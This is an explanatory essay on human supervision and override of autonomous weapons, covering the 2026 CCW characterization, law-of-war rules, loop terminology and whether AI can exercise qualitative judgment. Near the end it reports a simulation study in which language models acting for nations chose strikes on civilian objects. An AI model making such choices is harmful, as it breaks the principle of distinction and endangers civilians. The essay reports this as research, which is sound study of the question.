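# Human supervision and override of autonomous weapons

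## What is an autonomous weapon, and when can a person intervene?

An autonomous weapon is a weapon system that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without a person carrying out those steps. Engaging a target means applying force to it, and a single activation may lead to several engagements. Such weapons predate the current debate about artificial intelligence. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships against missiles and aircraft, entered service with the United States Navy in 1980, and more than twenty other states have adopted it. Sari (2026) points out in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that armed forces have so far used such systems mainly against objects that are military by nature, in places with few civilians. Machine learning is likely to widen the range of targets and the range of places where these systems are used.

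Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 parties decide by consensus. In February 2025, the US Congressional Research Service (2025) still found no single definition that everyone accepted. On 4 September 2026, the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (the expert group) adopted a common description in paragraph 25 of a report that also covers human control, testing and accountability. The group calls it a working characterization, which leaves governments free to change it in a later treaty.

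### The characterization of 2026

In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari quotes the main sentence of a definition. It defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as "a combination of one or more weapons and ...". The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by a human operator, and of doing so "in a way that results in loss of life".

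The draft definition of November 2024 covered systems that identify "and/or" select targets. The draft of May 2025 dropped identification, on the reasoning that selecting a target includes identifying it. Several states objected that these are separate phases of an attack, and the draft of December 2025 restored it. Under this wording, a system counts as an autonomous weapon only if it can identify, select and engage a target.

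The definition's scope depends largely on the phrase "capable of". Shortly before the adoption, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, read out the group's understanding that the phrase governs everything after it in the sentence, and that neither the purpose of the design nor the system's primary function matters, according to the United Nations transcript. China had proposed to cover only systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons". In the debate on 31 August, its delegate warned that equipment for marking or lighting up targets might kill someone in extreme circumstances and would then count as a lethal autonomous weapon (automatic transcript, United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). The chair replied with the example of the German 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun, which soldiers discovered was also excellent against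 tanks.

The chair's reply is convincing, since designers' intentions are a poor guide to how armies use a weapon. But a test based on capability covers a wide range of weapons. A ship's gun with an automatic mode would seem to count as autonomous even when its crew orders every burst. Czechia raised a similar worry about air and missile defences and devices that protect vehicles from incoming rockets, which must all react faster than people can.

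The phrase "loss of life" was the hardest to settle. Some delegations would accept the paragraph only if its main sentence mentioned lethal force. Panama's delegate asked what would follow if a civilian lost a limb in an attack and survived. Pakistan's delegate added that if coverage depended on the outcome, nobody could tell whether a system was covered until after it had fired. The adopted wording meets both objections by covering any system that can kill, even when a particular strike only injures someone or wrecks an empty vehicle. Subparagraph (b) confirms this. It is based on a clause in the December draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) about systems that "damage or destroy objects" or cause injury. Equipment that could not kill anyone, such as a radio jammer, is presumably not covered.

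Under subparagraph (a), a system still counts as autonomous if a person has programmed a category of targets or the characteristics of that category. Without this rule hardly any weapon would qualify, because a person always writes the target description that the machine uses. However, a system is not autonomous if the people who plan, decide on or carry out the attack have determined the specific target or "specific group of targets". The chair's example was a particular formation that the personnel have identified. So "the column now crossing that bridge" is a specific group, while "any tank in this valley" is a category. On this reading, a missile that homes in on one chosen aircraft is not an autonomous weapon.

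Several states thought the exclusion was too broad. Ireland's delegate argued that an operator's assessment of a target becomes less reliable the longer a system operates and the farther it travels. In response, the chair proposed on 31 August that people should also have to determine "the moment of engagement". Pakistan called this the most important improvement in the text. Singapore objected that even missiles and torpedoes already in service could not meet the requirement, because their targets move. Türkiye feared that it would bring in weapons whose target a person had chosen. The United Kingdom suggested replacing "moment" with "circumstances". The understandings that the chair read out before the adoption cover the group of targets but not timing, so a weapon sent after a formation that somebody saw an hour earlier is still hard to classify.

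The two parts of the paragraph also fit together awkwardly. The main sentence depends on what a system can do, but the exclusion depends on what people did with it on one occasion, so the same weapon could fall under the characterization in one use and not in another.

Decision-support systems, unlike autonomous weapons, propose targets or actions and leave the attack to people. *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a page by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, gives the example of a computer-vision system that draws an operator's attention to notable objects but cannot respond to them. The American Project Maven detects and classifies objects in video and satellite images for human analysts. Israel's Habsora reportedly checks whether a flagged telephone number is at a given address before it proposes a target. Sari classes both as decision support because at least one human decision comes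 between their output and any use of force. He concedes that this decision can be as little as confirming what is on the screen. If engineers removed that decision and connected the software to a gun, the combined system would be an autonomous weapon.

The 2026 wording makes it less clear which components count as part of the weapon. Earlier drafts required them to be "functionally integrated". Sari explains on EJIL: Talk! that this excluded a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, since the battery can fire without it. The new phrase, "operating together", is looser. In a network where one sensor finds a vehicle, a computer elsewhere checks it and a third unit strikes, the components that make up "the weapon" may change from one attack to the next. The chair maintained that the new phrase means the same as the old one, but Sari doubts it.

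### Three rules and an example

The law of war, or international humanitarian law, governs attacks with any weapon, and three of its rules matter most here.

The principle of distinction allows attacks only on combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. A civilian truck is protected, but it can become a lawful target while it carries ammunition to the front.

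Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The judgment depends on what the attacker could reasonably expect beforehand, not on the number of dead afterwards.

The legal duty to take precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and reduce harm to civilians. It also requires people to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

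An example with invented numbers shows how the rules apply to an autonomous weapon. An officer launches a loitering munition, a flying weapon that waits over an area, searches for a target and destroys itself in the attack. It spends one hour searching a 10-by-10-kilometre area for armoured vehicles. Civilian trucks also use the roads there.

Armoured vehicles are among the simpler targets to judge. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) contrasts tanks, military radars and warships, which are military by nature, with a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying passengers. A weapon launched against the bus may arrive after it has become civilian again. A tank is much less likely to change status, and the ICRC wants states to allow autonomous attacks only on objects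 that are military by nature. The trucks in the example are harder to judge. At 50 kilometres an hour, a truck crosses the box in twelve minutes, so the traffic the officer saw at launch could be completely replaced five times before the hour is up.

### One attack, step by step

The attack begins with planning, long before any weapon is launched. When NATO staffs have time, Sari writes, they collect candidate targets, check how accurate and recent the intelligence is, ask whether each candidate is a lawful military objective, rank those that pass and send the list to the units that will strike. They do the same checks more quickly for targets that turn up unexpectedly. At this stage the commander can still choose another weapon, wait for the roads to empty or drop the attack. No weapon in service performs this whole sequence by itself. The most commonly cited case is the Kargu-2, a Turkish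 loitering munition that, according to a United Nations panel, was used in Libya in 2020 and could "fire, forget and find". Even if the panel was right, Sari notes, its account does not establish that the munition vetted and approved targets.

Next, people set the parameters, which determine in advance much of what can go wrong. They write or choose a target profile, the description that the sensor data must match, and they set the area, the duration and any limit on the number of engagements. The officer in the example could shrink the box to a part without a through road, or shorten the hour to ten minutes.

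Activation is the last step that requires a person. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, see the core problem as the fact that whoever activates the weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, or when, or where. Lawyers disagree about what this means for the duty to verify targets. According to Sari, the ICRC holds that the user must complete verification before launch. Sari argues that this is impossible because the duty concerns the actual object under attack, which cannot be verified until the weapon has found it. If Sari is right, part of the duty remains after launch, and either a person or the machine has to fulfil it.

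During the search, the munition flies over the box while its sensors collect data. An operator with a working radio link can follow the flight, move or shrink the box, or call the munition back. Without a link, only the limits set in the earlier steps apply, such as a timer that ends the mission after an hour.

Sari finds that the expert group's debates use "identification" in at least five senses, ranging from detecting that something is there to establishing in law that it is a legitimate target. The munition's form of identification lies between these two, as it compares what its sensors register with the stored profile. The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition that attacks radars, compares the emissions it picks up with a library of hostile signatures. A match does not establish that the target is lawful, because an armoured ambulance built on the hull of a troop carrier may fit the profile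 and still be protected. A person who sees the image and knows what to look for can reject the match.

Selection, in the narrow sense, is the choice among the objects that match. If three vehicles match, the munition picks one by a programmed rule, such as choosing the nearest or the largest. An operator may be able to veto that vehicle and let the search continue. This is an override, a human decision that replaces or blocks the weapon's choice. It differs from deactivation, which ends the weapon's ability to attack.

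Once the munition dives, the operator has seconds to break off the attack, and can do so only if the designers included a way to abort and the signal gets through. The duty to cancel or suspend an unlawful attack still applies in those seconds, but an operator with no way to abort cannot act on it.

The assessment after an attack establishes what the munition hit and who was hurt. It comes too late to affect that target, but a commander can use it to hold back the next launch, correct the target profile or start an investigation. With a weapon that fires repeatedly, assessment is also part of the attack. Phalanx, for example, checks whether it has destroyed a missile and can then fire again. The crew may have a chance to stop it between bursts.

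### In, on and out of the loop

Soldiers and diplomats use three phrases to describe the human role. A person is in the loop if the weapon cannot engage a target until that person approves, and on the loop if that person watches the weapon and it engages unless they stop it. People are out of the loop if nobody can intervene after the weapon is activated. These phrases describe ways of using weapons rather than kinds of weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* explained in 2016 that a weapon occupies a range of autonomy, and its place on that range depends on the instructions it gets for a mission.

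The simplest case is Phalanx, a close-in gun on ships. In automatic mode it does everything from search to kill assessment without operator input, and the crew is on the loop, at least nominally. The crew can also set it to hold fire until somebody gives the order, which puts that person in the loop. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, says people can keep control of such defences fairly well because the user is on the spot and can switch the system off, and because the target profiles are simple, since they cover projectiles in the sky. However, there is little time to intervene. A missile at 300 metres a second covers the last three kilometres in ten seconds, and a sailor who needs longer than that to understand the situation is effectively out of the loop. The United Kingdom argued in 2018 that systems like Phalanx do not select their targets, because they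 detect them by parameters that a controller has specified.

An air-defence battery covers more sky and encounters more kinds of aircraft, some of them friendly or civilian. The American Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator orders each launch, and an automatic mode, in which the battery launches unless the operator stops it. The semi-automatic mode makes most sense when single aircraft approach and the crew has time to identify them. Against a salvo of missiles, approving every launch could take too long to save the battery and whatever it protects.

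Loitering munitions can work in all three ways. If the one in the example sends video and waits for approval before it dives, the officer is in the loop. If it reports its target and dives after ten seconds unless someone objects, the officer is on the loop. If it has no link, the officer is out of the loop from launch, as with the Harpy, which attacks any matching radar without further confirmation. A supervised attack can also become unsupervised in mid-flight if an enemy jams the link and the munition's software lets it continue alone.

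### The argument in premises

One argument for keeping people in charge of such weapons runs like this:

1. Some decisions in an attack need qualitative judgment, which means an assessment that depends on interpreting a situation or weighing values, and not only on measuring or counting.
2. Machines lack this judgment, because they have no common sense, cannot reason abstractly and have no sense of what a death means.
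3. Therefore people must keep certain powers over autonomous weapons, including powers to supervise them, to override their choices and to deactivate them.

The conclusion does not follow, because someone could accept both premises and reply that people supply the judgment in planning, before launch. Governments disagree on this point. Cameroon's delegate told the United Nations meeting that human design and programming are not enough to establish meaningful control at the moment when force is used. In the session before the adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that it does not read the report as requiring constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use.

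To get from its two premises to its conclusion, the argument also needs the unstated assumption that people with these powers notice enough of a machine's mistakes, early enough, to prevent harm that the machine would otherwise have done. Suppose the officer in the example has a veto but approves every match within two seconds because the munition has been right the last forty times. The officer then has the power that the conclusion requires but isn't exercising any judgment.

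## Which decisions in an attack need qualitative judgment?

The argument's first premise is that some decisions in an attack need qualitative judgment. In his *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* to the UN Human Rights Council, Heyns (2013) listed the abilities involved: human judgment, common sense, a grasp of the larger picture, an understanding of the intentions behind people's actions, an understanding of values, and a sense of where events are heading. He added that decisions over life and death may also require compassion and intuition. He wrote that robots deal well with quantities but have limited ability to make qualitative assessments.

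Heyns thought a weapon that only returns fire on a traditional battlefield might comply with the law of war, while one that had to distinguish a civilian carrying a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes might not. He did not specify which decisions depend on which ability in his list. The law of war mostly regulates what attackers do and what they should have known, so an ability matters legally only where an attacker needs it to follow a rule.

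### Recognising objects and judging people

With military equipment, telling a lawful target from an unlawful one can require only recognising an object. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues this about wars between regular armies, where much of the fighting aims to destroy tanks, aircraft and depots. Sensors can measure the relevant features, such as shape, speed and radar emissions.

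Even when a weapon can recognise its targets, somebody has to know where it will be used and decide how much doubt is tolerable there. The article mentions anti-tank weapons that might strike heavy construction vehicles. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a munition's target profile matches 95 per cent of tanks and 4 per cent of excavators. In an area with five tanks and fifty excavators, it would match an average of 4.75 tanks and two excavators, so about three in ten matches would be civilian. On a stretch of front without building sites, practically every match would be a tank.

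If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the law presumes that they are. In *Out of the Loop*, Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), two lawyers at the US Naval War College, argue that this applies only when the doubt would make a reasonable attacker hesitate. They say this depends on the value of the target, the danger to the attacker's own forces and the chance of another opportunity to attack.

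People are harder to judge than tanks because their legal status can change while their appearance stays the same. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions, protects anyone who is in the enemy's power, who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or who is unconscious or too badly hurt to fight back. The protection lasts as long as the person commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. A correct label such as "man in uniform, rifle on the ground" is not enough to determine whether he is protected, since he may be surrendering, unconscious or about to pick the rifle up.

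Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016), which calls for a ban, argues that the difficulty lies in judging human intention. To tell an active fighter from a civilian, or from a soldier who is injured or surrendering, an attacker has to interpret tone of voice, facial expression and body language in context. The report argues that people can do this because they identify with other people and can make sense of behaviour nobody foresaw, whereas a machine can't because its makers have to program it in advance. That description fits the software of 2016 better than that of 2026. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman argued in a briefing for the CCW's experts that military rules, unlike the rules in a computer program, always need interpretation for the situation at hand.

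*Bombs, Bots* makes a good case that an attacker can recognise surrender without guessing at hidden states of mind, because the treaty protects a soldier who *clearly expresses* the intention. The accepted signals are for soldiers to lay down their arms and raise their hands, pilots to waggle their wings, and ships to lower their flags. Software can learn to recognise these signals, and according to the article some existing systems already recognise them.

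A surrender gesture is easier to recognize than whether the conditions attached to surrender are met. A man who walks away from a trench with his hands up may be obeying the attackers' shouted order or trying to escape, and telling which requires knowing what happened a minute earlier. A soldier underneath a loitering munition also has no way of knowing whether it carries a camera or to whom he should surrender.

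The wounded may give no signal. In such cases, *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* relies on the rule that the law judges attackers by the information reasonably available to them at the time. Infantry clearing a trench can hear screams and look before they fire. The crew of a jet strafing the same trench can do neither, and the law does not hold them to what only the infantry could know. The same would apply to attackers using a munition with a crude sensor.

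On its own, this would reward armies for buying weapons that detect very little, but the duty to take precautions counters that incentive. Schmitt and Thurnher read the duty as requiring attackers to use any sensor, on the weapon or elsewhere, that would measurably improve identification, as far as militarily feasible. Whether anybody could have noticed the wounded man then depends partly on which weapon and sensors a person chose earlier.

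Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. Direct participation is hardest to judge in civil wars, where fighters often wear no uniform and civilians may carry rifles for their own safety. Someone who is shooting at soldiers is fairly easy to recognise, but a lookout or a man guiding mortar fire by mobile phone can also be taking a direct part, and on video both are doing something ordinary. *Bombs, Bots* describes a conservative program that would treat all such people as civilians until it had conclusive evidence. Heyns raised the same possibility in 2013, noting that a robot can move closer and "shoot second" where a frightened soldier may fire at an unknown figure by survival instinct.

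Human attackers do not always interpret the behavior of the people they target either. Schmitt and Thurnher point out that pilots routinely fire at aircraft beyond visual range, and that nobody seriously calls the weapons unlawful for that reason. In 1994, American F-15 pilots misidentified two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, even after a close visual pass, and shot them down.

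These replies weaken the argument from intention mainly where a person is presumed to be protected. A weapon that holds its fire because it cannot classify a lookout fails to attack a target, which may lead to deaths on its own side, but it does not kill a civilian by mistake. A uniformed soldier, however, is a lawful target until he surrenders or collapses, so a weapon that fails to detect the change kills someone whom the law protects. A rule of holding fire when in doubt does not help him if nothing in the sensor data raises a doubt.

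### Why proportionality has no common unit

Proportionality depends on values more directly than distinction does, because somebody has to decide when civilian harm is "excessive". According to Schmitt and Thurnher, the law has no accepted definition of the word, and it can't be defined by comparing the number of dead civilians with the number of dead enemy fighters. The military advantage of a strike also changes as the war progresses. Five civilian deaths in a strike on a command post may be acceptable in the first week and excessive once the enemy is close to defeat. Destroying a tank that is firing on friendly troops brings a greater military advantage than destroying one far behind the front.

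The usual test is whether a reasonable military commander would have launched the attack. Schmitt and Thurnher quote the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, as does Human Rights Watch. The commentary allows commanders a "fairly broad margin of judgment" and calls the assessment above all a matter of "common sense and good faith". At least one item on Heyns's list therefore appears in the standard commentary on the rule.

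Judging whether an attack is excessive is difficult partly because there is no agreed rate for converting military advantage into civilian deaths. Deaths can be counted, but military advantage consists of things like a delayed offensive or a broken chain of command. Anyone who compares the two uses an exchange rate, even if only implicitly. Let C be the expected number of civilian deaths, V the military advantage in some unit, and k the number of deaths that one unit of advantage can justify. An attack is excessive if C is greater than k × V. Better intelligence improves the estimate of C and perhaps of V, but it cannot determine k.

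Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel (2019), in *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate*, surveyed 289 academics from eleven countries who work on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public. Participants read about an attack on an enemy's main headquarters and another on a fairly small air base. Both descriptions stated that there was no less harmful way to gain the same advantage. Participants could then name the highest number of civilian deaths they would accept.

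Among the 99 officers who named a figure for the headquarters, the median was 50 and the middle half of answers ranged from 30 to 200. Among the 66 academics who named one, the median was 125 and the middle half ranged from 50 to 500.

Suppose planners expect a strike on this headquarters to kill 80 civilians, and they value the headquarters at V = 1. An officer with the median limit (k = 50) must call off the strike as excessive, because 80 is more than 50. An academic with the median limit (k = 125) would judge the same strike lawful. Both accept the estimate of 80 and apply the rule correctly. More precise information about the building would make them agree only if it moved the estimate below 50 or above 125.

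Officers and academics accepted more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base, as the rule implies, while the public's answers showed no clear difference. Combat experience made no real difference among the officers, but Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian deaths than American ones, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*. The journal version, *Unreliable protection* (2020), concludes that neither group of experts reached a reasonable degree of agreement. A questionnaire may exaggerate the disagreement, because a real staff has lawyers, intelligence reports and time to argue. Still, Sulitzeanu-Kenan said of the missing exchange rate that "nobody can actually say what this number should be".

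At least three quarters of the officers who named a limit would have accepted 20 deaths for the headquarters, and at least three quarters would have rejected 300. Many strikes presumably fall well outside the disputed range between 20 and 300, and for those a commander mostly needs a decent estimate of C.

For strikes inside the range, the study weakens the argument that people should stay in charge because they judge well. *In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical follow-up, argues that such wide disagreement casts serious doubt on the experts' ability to give practical guidance. If officers cannot agree on the right answer, nobody can show that a machine's answer is worse than theirs. There is still a reason to have an identifiable person choose the exchange rate and be accountable for it.

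### What armies already calculate

Armies put a number on the civilian harm they expect from an attack, which is one side of the proportionality comparison. In the American procedure, called collateral damage estimation, analysts estimate casualties from the weapon's precision and blast effect, the tactics of the attack, what the nearby buildings are made of, and how likely civilians are to be inside. Schmitt and Thurnher have no doubt that engineers could program a weapon to do the same, because the procedure uses objective data and algorithms. Human Rights Watch is more sceptical, because a machine that counts civilians near a target must first determine the status of everyone and everything around it.

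The higher the estimate of civilian harm, the more senior the commander who must approve the attack. For example, if a colonel may approve strikes with up to five expected civilian deaths, a strike with an estimate of six goes to a general. This threshold is separate from the legal limit. The colonel has the authority to approve a strike expected to kill five civilians to destroy one empty supply truck, but those deaths would very probably be excessive. A strike on a headquarters may well be lawful even if six deaths are expected.

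Whoever approves an attack still has to assess its military advantage and weigh it against the collateral damage estimate. In unplanned attacks, this often falls to the pilot or the commander on the ground. A contributor to the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog suggested that software could give objects such as schools a high factor in the damage calculation, but conceded that nobody had found a way to quantify the final weighing.

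### Thresholds set before launch

Schmitt and Thurnher propose that people do this weighing in advance. A person would decide how many civilian deaths destroying a certain type of target can justify, and the weapon would not attack if its estimate exceeded that number. Because a target's value depends on the situation, the number would have to be very conservative or adjustable. Their conservative example is one civilian per enemy tank, which they consider generally reasonable in intense fighting. If destroying a tank would not justify even one death at that stage of the war, the commander would not use the weapon.

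The survey gives some support to this idea. Officers who disagree about a toll of 80 may nearly all accept a toll of five, so a low threshold avoids the dispute. But the weapon then spares targets that many reasonable commanders would have attacked.

A threshold of one would let the munition in the earlier example dive at a tank next to a truck with a lone driver, but not at a tank next to a full bus. Its sensors would have to establish how many people are in the truck. Because the limit applies to each target separately, an armed drone that destroyed ten tanks could kill ten civilians without exceeding it. Whether ten deaths are acceptable depends on the military advantage of destroying all ten tanks, so a sensible version of the proposal would also cap total civilian deaths.

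When thresholds can be adjusted, judgment is again needed during the attack. Schmitt and Thurnher imagine operators who change the threshold by radio while the weapon is searching. They also expect software that raises it when the weapon finds a concentration of tanks, or adjusts it depending on whether a tank is heading towards or away from the front. The operator weighs harm against advantage again, whereas the software applies a generalisation that somebody made earlier, for instance that a tank driving away from the front matters less. That will usually be true, but the tank may be on its way to join a counter-attack elsewhere.

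Human Rights Watch rejects judging proportionality at launch, because proportionality depends on the conditions when the attack happens. In its view, the decision to deploy an autonomous weapon is not yet the decision to attack. *Bombs, Bots* takes the opposite position, arguing that a machine does not act but only executes a process, so the attack is the act of the person who launches it.

The article tests this with a hypothetical case. An enemy command centre in a city has five to ten civilians inside, including cleaners and secretaries. A precision bomb would kill everybody in the building. A small armed drone that recognises uniforms and weapons would kill the soldiers and three to five of the civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. The article argues that using the drone does not violate the principle of distinction, because the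 person who launches it directs it at the command centre, as they would the bomb. It also argues that the duty to minimise harm requires using the drone, because fewer civilians would die.

One objection is that the drone aims at the cleaner, while the bomb kills her along with the building. EJIL: Talk!'s *Joint Symposium* explains that proportionality covers only incidental harm, meaning harm that occurs during an attack on a military objective. If every shot is a separate attack, the cleaner's death is a failure to verify a target, and no military advantage can make up for it. If the whole mission is one attack, her death goes into the proportionality estimate.

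The drone is surely the better of these two weapons, whatever the right legal label. But if somebody watching its video could veto the shot at the cleaner without endangering the mission, even fewer civilians would die, so the duty to minimise harm would require the veto as well as the drone.

### Does the law already forbid leaving the weighing to machines?

In *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*, McFarland finds no rule that prescribes a particular kind or amount of human intervention. People bear the legal duties, so they need enough information about an attack and enough influence over the weapon to fulfil them. Limits on intervention are not new, since crews cannot steer some missiles in flight and mines lie in place for long periods without direct supervision. McFarland proposes treating intervention as risk management, in which people watch for developments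 that would make a violation unacceptably likely and respond to them.

In JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, Elliot Winter of Newcastle University quotes McFarland's remark that no rules seem to "necessarily preclude a degree of reliance on machines". Winter places this outside the prevailing opinion, which favours close supervision. But much of the opinion he cites concerns how states should design and use these weapons, while McFarland makes a modest claim about existing law. A degree of reliance on machines need not extend to the weighing itself.

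In the World Economic Forum's *Banning autonomous weapons is not the answer*, the British Army major Kathleen McKendrick argued in 2018 that no machine, however sophisticated, can assess proportionality, because machines are not moral agents. She concluded that international humanitarian law already prohibits any system that would have to make this assessment, so a new ban is unnecessary.

Her argument does not apply when the people using the weapon have done the weighing themselves. In 2015 Sebastian Wuschka claimed that any use of autonomous weapons breaches proportionality. In reply, *Autonomous weapon systems and proportionality* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2015) agreed that commanders could not at present delegate the proportionality analysis to machines, but denied that this made every use unlawful.

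A treaty would also probably add something, because it could settle how much a commander may decide at launch. Schmitt and Thurnher, McFarland, and Human Rights Watch disagree about this even though they all start from the same rules.

### Sorting the decisions

The decisions in an attack differ in how people can settle them, and for several, the need for qualitative judgment depends on where the weapon operates.

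| Decision | How people can settle it | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does this object match a tank, missile or radar? | By measurement | Few civilian objects look alike to the sensor |
| How far will the blast reach, and how many people are probably nearby? | By measurement | Current data on buildings and their use |
| How much doubt about a target is tolerable? | In advance, for a narrow setting | The mix of military and civilian traffic stays roughly the same |
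| How many civilian deaths can this type of target justify? | In advance, for a narrow setting | A low limit, a cap on the total and a stable military situation |
| Is this soldier surrendering, or unable to fight? | On the spot | Someone or something can observe the person closely |
| Is this unarmed person taking a direct part in the fighting? | On the spot, or in advance by treating all such people as civilians | The army accepts that some fighters will escape |
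| Has an attack under way become excessive? | On the spot | Up-to-date information on civilians and on the value of the target |
| Is another check of the target worth the risk and delay? | Usually on the spot | Knowledge of what else needs the same aircraft or sensors |

"On the spot" refers to the time of the decision rather than the place, so an operator a thousand kilometres away can make the decision if the data reach them. The last row follows from the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. Schmitt and Thurnher give the example of a surveillance drone that could confirm where enemy forces are before the attack. Sending the drone may not be feasible if the enemy would probably shoot it down, or if it could protect more civilians on another mission.

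An army can move some decisions out of the "on the spot" group by programming restraint. For example, it can program a munition to break off an attack on a tank if a bus stops beside it. Nobody has to weigh the passengers against the tank during the attack, because a person made that value judgment beforehand. But the munition must still detect the bus and classify it as possibly carrying people. A wounded soldier lying behind the tank is a harder case, because a sensor built to find vehicles may not detect him.

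## Do machines still lack common sense and abstract reasoning?

The argument's second premise is that machines lack qualitative judgment, partly because they have no common sense and cannot reason abstractly. Some people who say this mean that no machine can exercise such judgment, while others mean only that the computer inside a given weapon cannot. Still others mean that nobody can verify how well a weapon will judge in conditions where nobody has tested it.

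Scientific American's 2024 opinion piece *We Cannot Cede Control of Weapons to Artificial Intelligence* makes the broadest claim, describing an autonomous weapon as a machine "Unable to ever make true human judgement". That was easy to defend in 2013, when Heyns drew up his list of human abilities. It is much harder to defend now, but progress in AI does not refute the narrower claims. An AI's proof in number theory shows that some machine can reason abstractly, but has no bearing on whether a particular drone can tell a stretcher from a rocket launcher.

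### Abstract reasoning in the best models

In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open question about which optimisation problems computers can solve even approximately. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a mathematician who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. In software, Anthropic's model Claude translated about 535,000 lines of code into another programming language in 11 days with one engineer supervising, according to Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026).

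A sceptic could answer that mathematics and programming are special cases, because models can learn from an enormous written record of both. The ARC-AGI-3 test provides no such record. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to find out by trial and error what the controls do and what counts as winning. In spring 2026 the best models did very badly on it. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported scores of 0.43 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. In one common failure, a model understood what a single move did but misunderstood the game as a whole.

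By September this had changed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 99.9 per cent. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public on the games, and at its highest effort setting GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful player on 96 per cent of the levels. In November GPT-6.2 reached 100 per cent on ARC Prize's leaderboard, and the best models from Google and Anthropic scored above 97 per cent.

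The claim that no machine can reason abstractly is therefore false. But these games differ greatly from a battlefield, because their rules are fixed and their goals closed-ended. ARC Prize writes that they do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

### Common sense and the law of war

Common sense is harder to define, but Trabucco and Heller give an example in *Beyond the Ban*. Several women are cutting grass with metal sickles in an area where enemy forces have attacked before. To see that the women are protected, an attacker has to recognise ordinary clothes, tell sickles from rifles, and understand that the women are cutting grass and not digging a fighting position. Most of this is recognition, but understanding the activity takes background knowledge, such as the fact that people cut grass to feed their animals, even during a war. The roboticist Noel Sharkey,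 whom Trabucco and Heller quote, thought that giving weapons this kind of common-sense reasoning was likely "computationally intractable".

A lack of background knowledge is no longer the main obstacle for large language models. In HellaSwag, an older test of common sense, a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 had scored 95.3 per cent, about as well as people do, so the test is of little use for measuring later models. A 2026 model given a description of the women would almost certainly conclude that they were doing farm work.

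But in a written description, somebody has already identified the sickles. A camera several hundred metres away may show the thin object in a person's hand as only a few grey pixels, which could be a sickle or a rifle. A model with plenty of common sense about farming can still mistake one for the other.

Applying the law of war takes more than knowledge of everyday life. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested how language models choose targets. GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 acted for nations in 90 multi-turn crisis simulations set in three regions. All three models attacked civilian objects, in breach of the principle of distinction, at rates ranging from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, and Gemini-2.5 chose 0.90. The study's average score for simulated civilian casualties also rose as the crises went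 on, from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

These models were old by the end of 2026, and Drinkall used the commercial versions without adapting them for military work. The simulations measured only what the models did, so they cannot show whether the same models would have passed a written exam on the law.

A more recent test does examine legal reasoning, though in human rights law. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (Thais, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) scored models on realistic scenarios built with human rights lawyers and other professionals, using tasks such as applying a rule and proposing a remedy. Overall accuracy ranged from 34 to 58 per cent across models, and accuracy on single tasks ranged from under 3 to 77 per cent. Human rights law differs from the law of war, and the set of scenarios was a pilot, but these results are poor compared with AI's performance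 in mathematics, where it was proving famous conjectures the same year. Models can practise proofs millions of times because a computer can reliably check each line, but there is no similarly reliable way to check whether a remedy is adequate or civilian harm is excessive.

### What runs on a small drone

A small attack drone with automatic targeting typically carries two programs, a detector and a tracker. The detector is a neural network that takes one frame of video, draws boxes around parts of it, and gives each box a label such as "tank" and a score between 0 and 1. The software discards every box that scores below a set threshold. Once a person or a programmed rule has picked one of the remaining boxes, the tracker looks for the most similar patch in the next frame, and the autopilot steers to keep that patch in the middle of the picture until impact. No step deals with why a vehicle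 is where it is or what the people around it are trying to do.

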